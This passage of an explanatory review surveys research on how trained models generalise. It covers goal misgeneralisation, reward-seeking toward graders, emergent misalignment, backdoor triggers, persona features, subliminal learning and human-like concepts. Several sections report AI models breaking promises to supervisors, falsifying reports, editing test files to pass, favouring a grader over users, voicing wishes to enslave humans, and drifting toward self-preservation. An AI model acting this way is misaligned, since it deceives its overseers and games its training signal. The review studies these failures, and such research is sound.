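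The objection is convincing for the original CoinRun experiment, which is a cue-conflict test and measures a preference. It is weaker for the maze in which the cheese moved around, because the agent went to the corner even though doing so sometimes failed. Even where the objection holds, the problem still matters in practice, because developers cannot include every combination of circumstances in training, and an agent's behaviour in the combinations they leave out depends on what it happened to learn.

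One response is to give the agent more information about new situations without telling it the correct goal. A 2023 paper, *CoinRun*, describes an agent that kept learning on levels with the coin in new places, received no reward information there, and still generalised to the coin. Seeing that the coin is not always at the end of the level may help an agent treat the two as separate possible goals, although nothing in those levels identifies the right one.

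A game-playing agent that starts from random weights has no prior information about what its designers wanted. A large language model's training data includes a great deal of text about what people want from AI models, so a lack of information about the intended goal is not enough to explain why such a model fails to pursue it.

### Doing what the grader wants

Language models trained with reinforcement learning usually get their rewards from a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model could learn to do what users and developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to score highly. The two policies behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about the grader.

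The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate a described behaviour. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

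The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

rate of behaviour f when the grader wants f and the users don't − rate of f when the users want f and the grader doesn't

A positive result means the model favours the grader's preferences. Teaching a model only what the grader wants would not work, because the model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. The method was tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. In most tests, it correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. It did less well with the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

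They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law at later stages. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

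In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Broken promises, early stage | Broken promises, late stage |
|---|---|---|
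| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. It kept its promise for the grader but mostly not for the leadership, although it had read that the leadership wanted it to. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

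Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In conflicts over one coding style, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

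The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and OpenAI did not release any of the stages tested. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and fine-tuning repeatedly before the method worked, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. If some documents were more convincing than others, a model could look more inclined to follow the grader than it is, but this would not explain why later stages followed the grader more.

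A reward-seeking model has learned a human concept, "what the grader will reward", that correlated with the intended one in training. In CoinRun, new coin positions made running to the end fail. Variety alone does not penalise reward-seeking in the same way, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns a high reward in every new training environment.

### Which strategies spread during training

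More varied training might even make reward-seeking more common. *Physics of RL* gives a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training allows reward-seeking to dominate even if it is very rare at first.

As a made-up example, suppose that for each environment a model has a separate habit that earns full reward only there, with a starting weight of 0.01. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts at only 0.0001. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment. After 20 rounds in one environment, that environment's habit is still 100 times as strong as reward-seeking, because both have doubled 20 times. If the 20 rounds are split evenly over 10 environments, each habit doubles only twice and reaches 0.04. Reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and reaches about 105, more than 2,000 times the weight of any one habit.

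Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They argue that developers need to know which pressures make misaligned traits more common before they can address the root cause.

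The toy model's argument about variety explains why general strategies beat narrow habits, but not why reward-seeking should beat trying to do what the user wants, which also works across environments if the graders are accurate. Which of the two wins depends on how common each is at the start of training and how often the graders reward something the user would not want. Each such error gives reward-seeking an advantage.

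If training mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, training can damage abilities that look unrelated to the reward. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* demonstrates this with a language model fine-tuned to mix several policies, each of which behaves differently depending on a cue in the prompt. For example, one policy might solve problems with tag A and fail on those with tag B, while another does the opposite. If the model uses each policy half the time, it solves half of both kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning on problems with tag A rewards only the first policy, so the model comes to use it all the time and solves none of the problems with tag B.

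In the experiment, the questions were identical apart from the tag, but training on either set reduced performance on the other to zero. The researchers built the mixture on purpose and note that it may not resemble failures that arise naturally. The experiment still shows that a training score can rise because the model switches between existing policies, each with its own response to the cue, even if none of those policies improves.

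## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a language model broadly

When reinforcement learning rewards one of several behaviours a model already has, the model can switch to that behaviour everywhere. Fine-tuning on a single narrow task sometimes has a similar but much larger effect. If every training example contains bad code, the examples fit both "write bad code" and "behave badly", and none of them penalises the broader rule. How the model behaves outside coding depends on which rule it learns.

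### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers did not point out the flaw.

As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. But it also changed in conversations unrelated to code. When asked questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. A second language model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50%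 for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this broader change emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiments found a rate of 20% on the eight selected questions but only 6% on a pre-registered set of 48.

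The most informative part of the study is a comparison of training sets.

| Training data | Effect outside coding |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code in reply to similar requests | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a security course | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model complies with more harmful requests, but without the broad misalignment |

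The same code had a different effect when the user asked for it, which would be unexpected if the model had picked up a style of programming. The request changes what the code implies about its author. Giving a teacher a flawed program for a security course is helpful, but slipping the same flaw into a stranger's website is incompetent or malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent, as well as the content of its answers, causes the broad change.

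The last row shows that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of safety training. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The effect also occurred in a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. That model answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a small web program. They warn that the exact rates are unreliable here, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

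The security-course result could also mean that the model learned to behave badly only when it sees that kind of request. The test questions contained no such request, so they could have missed this change. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, which shows that such conditional behaviour is possible. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model that is still misaligned when the context contains certain triggers. Good behaviour on ordinary questions is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model has not changed broadly.

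The comparison also did not replicate in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. The first weight update did differ in the expected direction, pushing the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly when nobody had asked for the flaws. The implied intent had some effect on the direction of training, but at this size it did not produce the expected difference in the model's answers.

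### Old bird names

The broad change does not have to be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use old names for birds. Afterwards it responded as if the present were the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds.

The training data fit both "use old names for birds" and "write like someone from the nineteenth century". Memorising a list of names would not explain a change in the model's other answers. The historical period that connects the names is a human concept, and a person who saw the list might also guess that it came from an old book. The inference from the names to the period therefore looks human, but applying it to the model's own behaviour does not, because a person who learned the names would not start acting as if they lived in the nineteenth century.

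### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation of such results, the Persona Selection Model. During pretraining, a language model learns to write in the voices of many different characters, or personas, because its training text has many different authors. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this account, further fine-tuning is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

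A calculation with invented numbers shows how narrow fine-tuning could have a broad effect. Suppose the model initially puts the odds at 999 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful character rather than a malicious one. A careful character answers an ordinary request with flawed code 20% of the time, and a malicious character does so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each training example of flawed code multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After 5 examples the two characters are about equally likely, since 4⁵ = 1,024. After 10, the malicious character is favoured by about 1,000 to 1. A malicious character also gives harmful answers about medicine and politics, so the model's behaviour changes on those subjects too.

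If the user asks for flawed code, both characters are nearly equally likely to write it, so each example barely changes the odds between them and the Assistant remains careful. This matches how GPT-4o's behaviour differed when the training requests said the code was for a security course. By the same reasoning, training on old bird names would raise the odds of a nineteenth-century author.

The calculation implies that 6,000 examples would leave no doubt about the character, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. A malicious character might behave well most of the time, but that leaves unexplained when it behaves badly. Fine-tuning also works by adjusting weights, and the result need not resemble such a calculation.

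Another explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that behaving badly in general is a more efficient and more stable solution than behaving badly only on the training topic. This resembles the simplicity bias of image classifiers, since "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else".

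Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They checked whether any run learned the financial task at least as well as another while behaving better elsewhere. The differences between runs were small and shrank as the researchers sampled more answers. This supports the idea that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution, although the experiment used only one dataset and one model.

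### Features for villains

If fine-tuning selects a character, it should change features of the model that correspond to characters. OpenAI researchers found such a feature in GPT-4o and called it a "toxic persona". It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, which made 17% to 35% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. This fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to bypass the model's rules. It weakened features for refusals,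 safety guidance and the model's identity as an assistant.

The researchers then picked about 30 suspicious features per model and added them to the activations of well-behaved models. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. The strongest, in the largest Gemma model, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features that had also shifted almost never caused misalignment. Adjusting a single feature could also make some misaligned models behave well again, with misalignment rates as low as about 1%. The features that changed most in fine-tuning did not have the strongest effects, so a large change is poor evidence that a feature has a strong effect.

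Nadaf searched for the relevant structure before any harmful training. The Qwen model processed the same answer twice, once after a description of its author as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the author as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected the description. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for the four areas overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

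Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, with and without removing the shared directions from the activations at every step.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

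The directions existed before the harmful training, and both removing and adding them had the expected effect, which is good evidence that the training uses something the model already has. But training without them also eliminated bad advice on the training topic itself, with the score for the trained behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, which would prevent broad misalignment by stopping the model from learning the bad advice at all. Nadaf did not run the test that would separate these possibilities. Removing the directions from a model that had already learned the bad advice eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. Other mechanisms may also produce the misalignment after training, or removing the directions may work less well at that stage.

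The origin of the persona structure is also uncertain. Nadaf's model had already been trained as an assistant, which could have created or sharpened the directions. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

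This need not contradict the persona account, since a story about a villain is evidence about the villain and not about the Assistant. It could also mean that something in machine-written text matters. Zhang and colleagues used human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers caused a lesser degree of it. Machine-written text is therefore not essential when the examples are questions and answers. The result for upvoted answers also shows that apparently harmless training examples can have some of the same effect.

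### Owls in the numbers

In all these cases, a person could in principle work out the broader lesson from the examples, which nobody can do in cases of *subliminal learning*. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

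Misalignment spread the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but almost 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were still misaligned. The rate was below 1% for students of aligned teachers. Correct solutions to school maths problems also transmitted misalignment, even after another model had removed any that looked suspicious.

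The number sequences apparently contained no hidden reference to owls that a model could read. Putting the same examples in a prompt had no effect on a model's preferences. Transmission also generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A simple linear model shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by d. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by d · x. If the student takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher, its weights change by

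step size × (d · x) × x

To see how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

step size × (d · x)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves partly along it. The input can be anything, including a number sequence that has nothing to do with owls. If the student instead starts with weights that differ from the teacher's original ones by a gap g, the result is

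step size × [(d · x)² + (g · x)(d · x)]

The second term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first, so imitation may move the student in either direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks in general, provided the steps are small enough. They also trained a small network on random images to imitate only a teacher's extra outputs, which had no connection with digits. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any, as long as it had started with the same weights as its teacher.

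The persona account does not explain this. The student acquires a trait that people can describe, but the feature that transmits it is unusually alien. A number sequence transmits a love of owls only to a model with the right weights, whereas the hidden patterns in adversarial images often work on networks of different designs, so they are at least partly a property of the images.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may explain some earlier cases of emergent misalignment. In one possible case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a copy of itself that was instructed to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666, but Cloud and colleagues later showed that misalignment can pass between models without such numbers. Subliminal learning is a much less likely explanation for the results of Vetter and colleagues, because Claude wrote the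 harmful answers and the models that became misaligned came from three other families.

Models can also miss a meaning that any human reader would get. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can fail to learn negations in their training text. A model that misses the "not" in a sentence is left with the claim the sentence denies. Earlier work on the "reversal curse" found that a model trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A". These failures make it risky to assume that fine-tuning will teach a model what a person would conclude from the same text.

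### Misalignment that depends on the question

How misaligned a fine-tuned model's answers are depends heavily on how similar the question is to the training data. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer as a Python program. Some models that had seemed unaffected became misaligned only in this format. Models trained on the evil number sequences were most misaligned when the researchers surrounded a question with text that made it look like the training prompts. If fine-tuning simply replaced the Assistant with a villain, the misalignment should appear whatever the question.

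Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and recorded the activations of each model before fine-tuning. They then measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. (A rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two lists put items in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.)

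They compared this with two ways of prompting a model to act as an evil character.

| Source of the harmful behaviour | Average correlation between distance and harm |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergently misaligned models have not adopted a general evil persona. But their averages combine very different results from different models. With an instruction to be evil, the correlation was −0.66 for one model, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for another. The −0.73 figure also comes from each model's best-performing layer and from scores averaged over groups of prompts, so it is weak evidence about single prompts. For the datasets of bad advice, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model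 more room to say something harmful. This was not a problem for insecure code.

The effect of the training data's format is harder to reconcile with a general persona. The researchers changed the form of datasets while keeping the content the same, for example by turning bad medical advice into programming tasks. The coding versions caused much less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5%. If a model had learned only the concept of a harmful assistant, it should become about as misaligned from harmful code as from harmful advice. The advice versions were closer in form to the test questions, which were requests for advice or opinions.

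The format of the training data may also explain some of the similarity between misaligned models. Nadaf found that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three datasets are written as advice. When Li and colleagues compared bad medical advice with insecure code in one model, the directions were almost unrelated, which is inconsistent with a single direction for "evil". Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

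These results are stronger evidence against the idea that fine-tuning changes the model's character everywhere than against the idea that models learn personas. A model could learn that the Assistant is malicious only in one kind of conversation, just as a person can be honest at home and crooked at work. But the persona account then needs a way to predict where each character will appear, and distance from the training data already predicts much of this without reference to characters.

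### Characters that lose their shape

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, including a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. For each character, the models rated 30 statements from 0 to 5, ten times each.

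After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale, 0 or 5, for 73% of its answers, up from 19% before training. Training on secure code also raised the share, to 48%. Across four model families, models became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character. The measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

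Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The damage specific to insecure code does not seem to come from a general loss of ability, since the models did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o could still return the right number in a simple lookup task with the same response format.

The answers did not much resemble a villain's either. Models told to play toxic characters rated care and fairness low, whereas most models trained on insecure code, when not playing any character, rated nearly all the moral values high. Costa and Vicente accept that a model may both shift towards darker characters and become worse at telling characters apart. If so, calling its new behaviour a persona overstates how coherent it is.

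### Twenty-four traits and their side effects

Emergent misalignment is only one example, and researchers studied it because it was surprising. A broader test is to teach a model many traits and record what else changes. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, risk-taking, sycophancy and claiming to be sentient.

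They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. There were four ways to strengthen a trait, though not every model received all four:

- an instruction in the system prompt
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning that rewarded answers showing the trait

Another language model then scored the answers for all 24 traits from 0 to 100. The researchers use "spillover" to mean a change in a trait they had not targeted. To calculate it, they turn each score s into a probability, (s + 0.5)/101, and take its log-odds. They average these over the test questions for a trait, subtract the average measured before training, and divide by the trait's typical spread. The conversion gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100, where scores have little room to move. For example, a score of 50 becomes 0 and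 90 becomes about 2.15, so if the spread is 2, a rise from 50 to 90 counts as a change of about 1.1.

Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait. The researchers then tested several ways to predict which traits would change after fine-tuning.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
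| An instruction in the same model's system prompt | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning that model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
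| The reverse experiment, with the two traits swapped | 0.18 |

People who score high on narcissism tend to score low on honesty and humility, so the prediction from human traits is that training a model to be narcissistic should make it less honest and humble. The correlation of 0.32 shows that this reasoning has some value, and it rose to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly connected in people. The researchers also found three groups of traits that changed together, which were similar in all three models and would make sense to a psychologist. One combined narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking, one contrasted caring with punitiveness and spite, and one combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

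The correlation of 0.71 is a rough guide to how predictable the side effects were. They were far from random, but human psychology left most of the pattern unexplained. Hunter and colleagues estimate that it captured about half of the predictable signal, by comparing 0.32 with 0.69, the average agreement between pairs of models. Squaring the correlations, as is usual when measuring shared variation, gives a proportion closer to a fifth.

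Agreement between models does not establish that they share human-like concepts. All three were trained on the same texts, so a quirk of those texts could have affected them all. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Llama model trained on another model's ordinary answers often moved towards the other model's traits, although nobody had asked for any trait.

Fine-tuning on cooperation was predicted to make the models kinder, but it lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each and raised punitiveness by 0.62. It also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. The models may have learned cooperation as doing what people ask, which is a human concept but not the intended one. That could explain the compliance, but not the punitiveness. Part of the increase in compliance may have nothing to do with cooperation, since fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits also raised its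 compliance with harmful requests, by an average of 0.56.

This general drift is a problem for any explanation based on the trait being taught. Predicting the model's average side effects for every fine-tuning run worked much better than predicting from human psychology (0.58 against 0.32). Qwen3.5-9B drifted mostly towards its base version, so fine-tuning may partly undo the character its developers gave it. Some behaviour that seems to be learned from narrow data could instead come from losing the effects of earlier training.

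Side effects also often ran in only one direction. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but training for narcissism barely changed honesty and humility. Human correlations cannot capture this, because the correlation between two traits is the same in both directions. Even in people, a correlation does not show that changing one trait would change the other. A poor prediction is therefore only limited evidence that a model's concept of a trait differs from ours.

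The side effects depend on the training method, which is stronger evidence against the simplest persona account. If every method selected the same character, the side effects should be similar. But when reinforcement learning and fine-tuning targeted the same trait, their side effects correlated at only 0.42. For Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects of fine-tuning and of putting examples in the prompt correlated at 0.16. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the Persona Selection Model points in the right direction but leaves out a great deal.

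Their study has several limits. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary with the random seed. Some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by definition, and no set of natural answers expresses just one trait. A single language model scored everything, although a second one largely agreed with it on a sample of 1,200 answers. Claude also produced the table of expected human correlations from a written summary of the psychological literature, so the figure of 0.32 partly measures how well Claude turned that summary into numbers.

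Fine-tuning also failed to strengthen some traits, including agreeableness and care for the user in two of the models. The researchers excluded those runs, so the results cover fewer attempts to teach kindness than one would expect from the list of 24 traits. Of the seemingly harmless traits that fine-tuning did strengthen, claiming sentience led to the largest increase in a worrying trait, raising self-preservation by 1.10. The researchers recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when the trained trait seems harmless.

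## Comparing models' concepts with people's

Correlations between human traits predicted some side effects of fine-tuning, but they are an indirect test of whether a model and a person share a concept. Psychologists infer people's concepts more directly, from behaviour such as which things a person finds similar, and many of their tasks also work on neural networks.

### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The instructions don't define "like", so the choices show which properties people use unprompted. Researchers have collected 4.7 million such choices from more than 12,000 people, using pictures of 1,854 everyday objects.

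An image classifier can also be tested on picking the odd one out of three pictures. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) finds the two pictures with the most similar activations, takes the third as the network's choice, and counts how often this matches the human choice. Random guessing would match a third of the time. Even a perfect model of the average person would match only about 67% of the time, because people disagree with one another.

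To find out what the choices depend on, researchers give each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions. They calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the products. An algorithm adjusts the weights until they predict the choices well, and people then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. Here is an example with invented weights and only two dimensions.

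| | People: animal | People: green | Network: animal | Network: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fern | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Frog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, people pair the lizard with the dog (similarity 2 × 2 = 4) rather than the fern (1 × 2 = 2), while the network pairs it with the fern (2 × 4 = 8) rather than the dog (1 × 1 = 1). Given a lizard, a frog and a brick, both pick the brick as the odd one out, but for different reasons. For people, 4 of the 6 points of similarity between the lizard and the frog come from being animals, while for the network, 8 of the 9 points come from being green.

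Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived 68 dimensions from human choices and 70 from 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image classifier. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, labelled each one as visual (such as "round"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties, although CLIP, which learned from pictures with text, did so less.

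Similarities between objects in VGG-16 correlated at 0.55 with those in people, and the best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80. But dimensions that seemed to match could differ. The network's "animal" dimension was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for cages and mesh. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so this may be a spurious feature mixed into what looked like a human concept. Standard methods for visualising a network's features had made its dimensions look coherent, and only the direct comparison with people revealed the problem.

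### Properties that models know but do not use

Language models can do the task too. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given pictures. They derived 66 dimensions for each model, and 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension.

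Neither model had dimensions matching the human ones for red, white and black. The models also had narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock, where people had broader ones. ChatGPT might have missed colour because it only read descriptions, but Gemini saw the pictures, so it may have recognised the colours without using them to judge similarity. Both models are long out of date, so these gaps may have closed.

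*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the meanings of about 4,400 words in people and language models. The models matched people less closely on features connected with the senses and movement than on other features.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) suggests that the problem for newer models is largely in using their knowledge of concepts. In the study, 21 models rated how strongly nouns relate to each of 14 named dimensions. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.87. Agreement was much lower when the models listed a word's properties freely. On the 93 words in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings but only 32% for free lists.

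A high score on similarity judgements is good evidence that a model groups everyday objects much as people do, but it does not establish that the model groups them by the same properties, or that it will use those properties in a different task.

### Training a network on human judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained networks to agree with people, rather than only measuring agreement. Human judgements are expensive, so they first made a teacher by fitting a linear transformation of a large vision model's features to the existing odd-one-out choices. The teacher matched 61.7% of held-out choices, not far below the 67% ceiling. The original model evidently contained most of the necessary information but weighted it differently from people. The researchers then used the teacher to generate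 judgements for many ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned other vision models on these judgements.

The models were tested on new human judgements at three levels of abstraction. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the majority of people, as a range across models.

| Kind of judgement | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
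| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The right answer is the one most people chose, and individuals often choose differently, so a model's score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with one another. Before training, the models were good at finding the picture from a different category but poor at judging how broad categories relate. One scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Its activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, its activations for lizards were closer to those for other animals.

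The trained models also tended to be less certain about choices that took people longer. They usually generalised better, too. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests where a model had to learn each category from one labelled picture, and rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

This is stronger evidence that human-like organisation helps than a correlation across existing models, because the researchers changed the organisation themselves. But some of the benefit may have come from other things the models learned from a large and capable teacher. The judgements also concern how objects relate to each other, so a model could match them closely and still be sensitive to fine pixel patterns when classifying pictures.

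### Comparing nearest neighbours

Researchers can also compare models using their activations instead of their judgements. A picture's activations at one layer define a point in a high-dimensional space, and researchers can check whether the same pictures lie close together in two models' spaces. They can't compare the coordinates directly, because the number of activations can differ between models and individual activations have no common meaning.

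One way to compare two models is to find each input's k nearest neighbours in each model and count how many neighbours appear in both sets. For example, with k set to 2, an image model's neighbours for six pictures could be compared with a language model's neighbours for their captions.

| Input | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
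| Apple | Tomato, pear | Pear, tomato | 1 |
| Pear | Apple, tomato | Apple, tomato | 1 |
| Tomato | Apple, fire engine | Apple, pear | 0.5 |
| Fire engine | Tomato, bus | Ambulance, bus | 0.5 |
| Ambulance | Bus, fire engine | Fire engine, bus | 1 |
| Bus | Ambulance, fire engine | Ambulance, fire engine | 1 |

The average is 5/6, or 0.83. For two unrelated models with n inputs, the expected score is k/(n − 1), or 2/5 = 0.4 here. Both models group objects by kind, but the image model also places a tomato near a fire engine because both are red.

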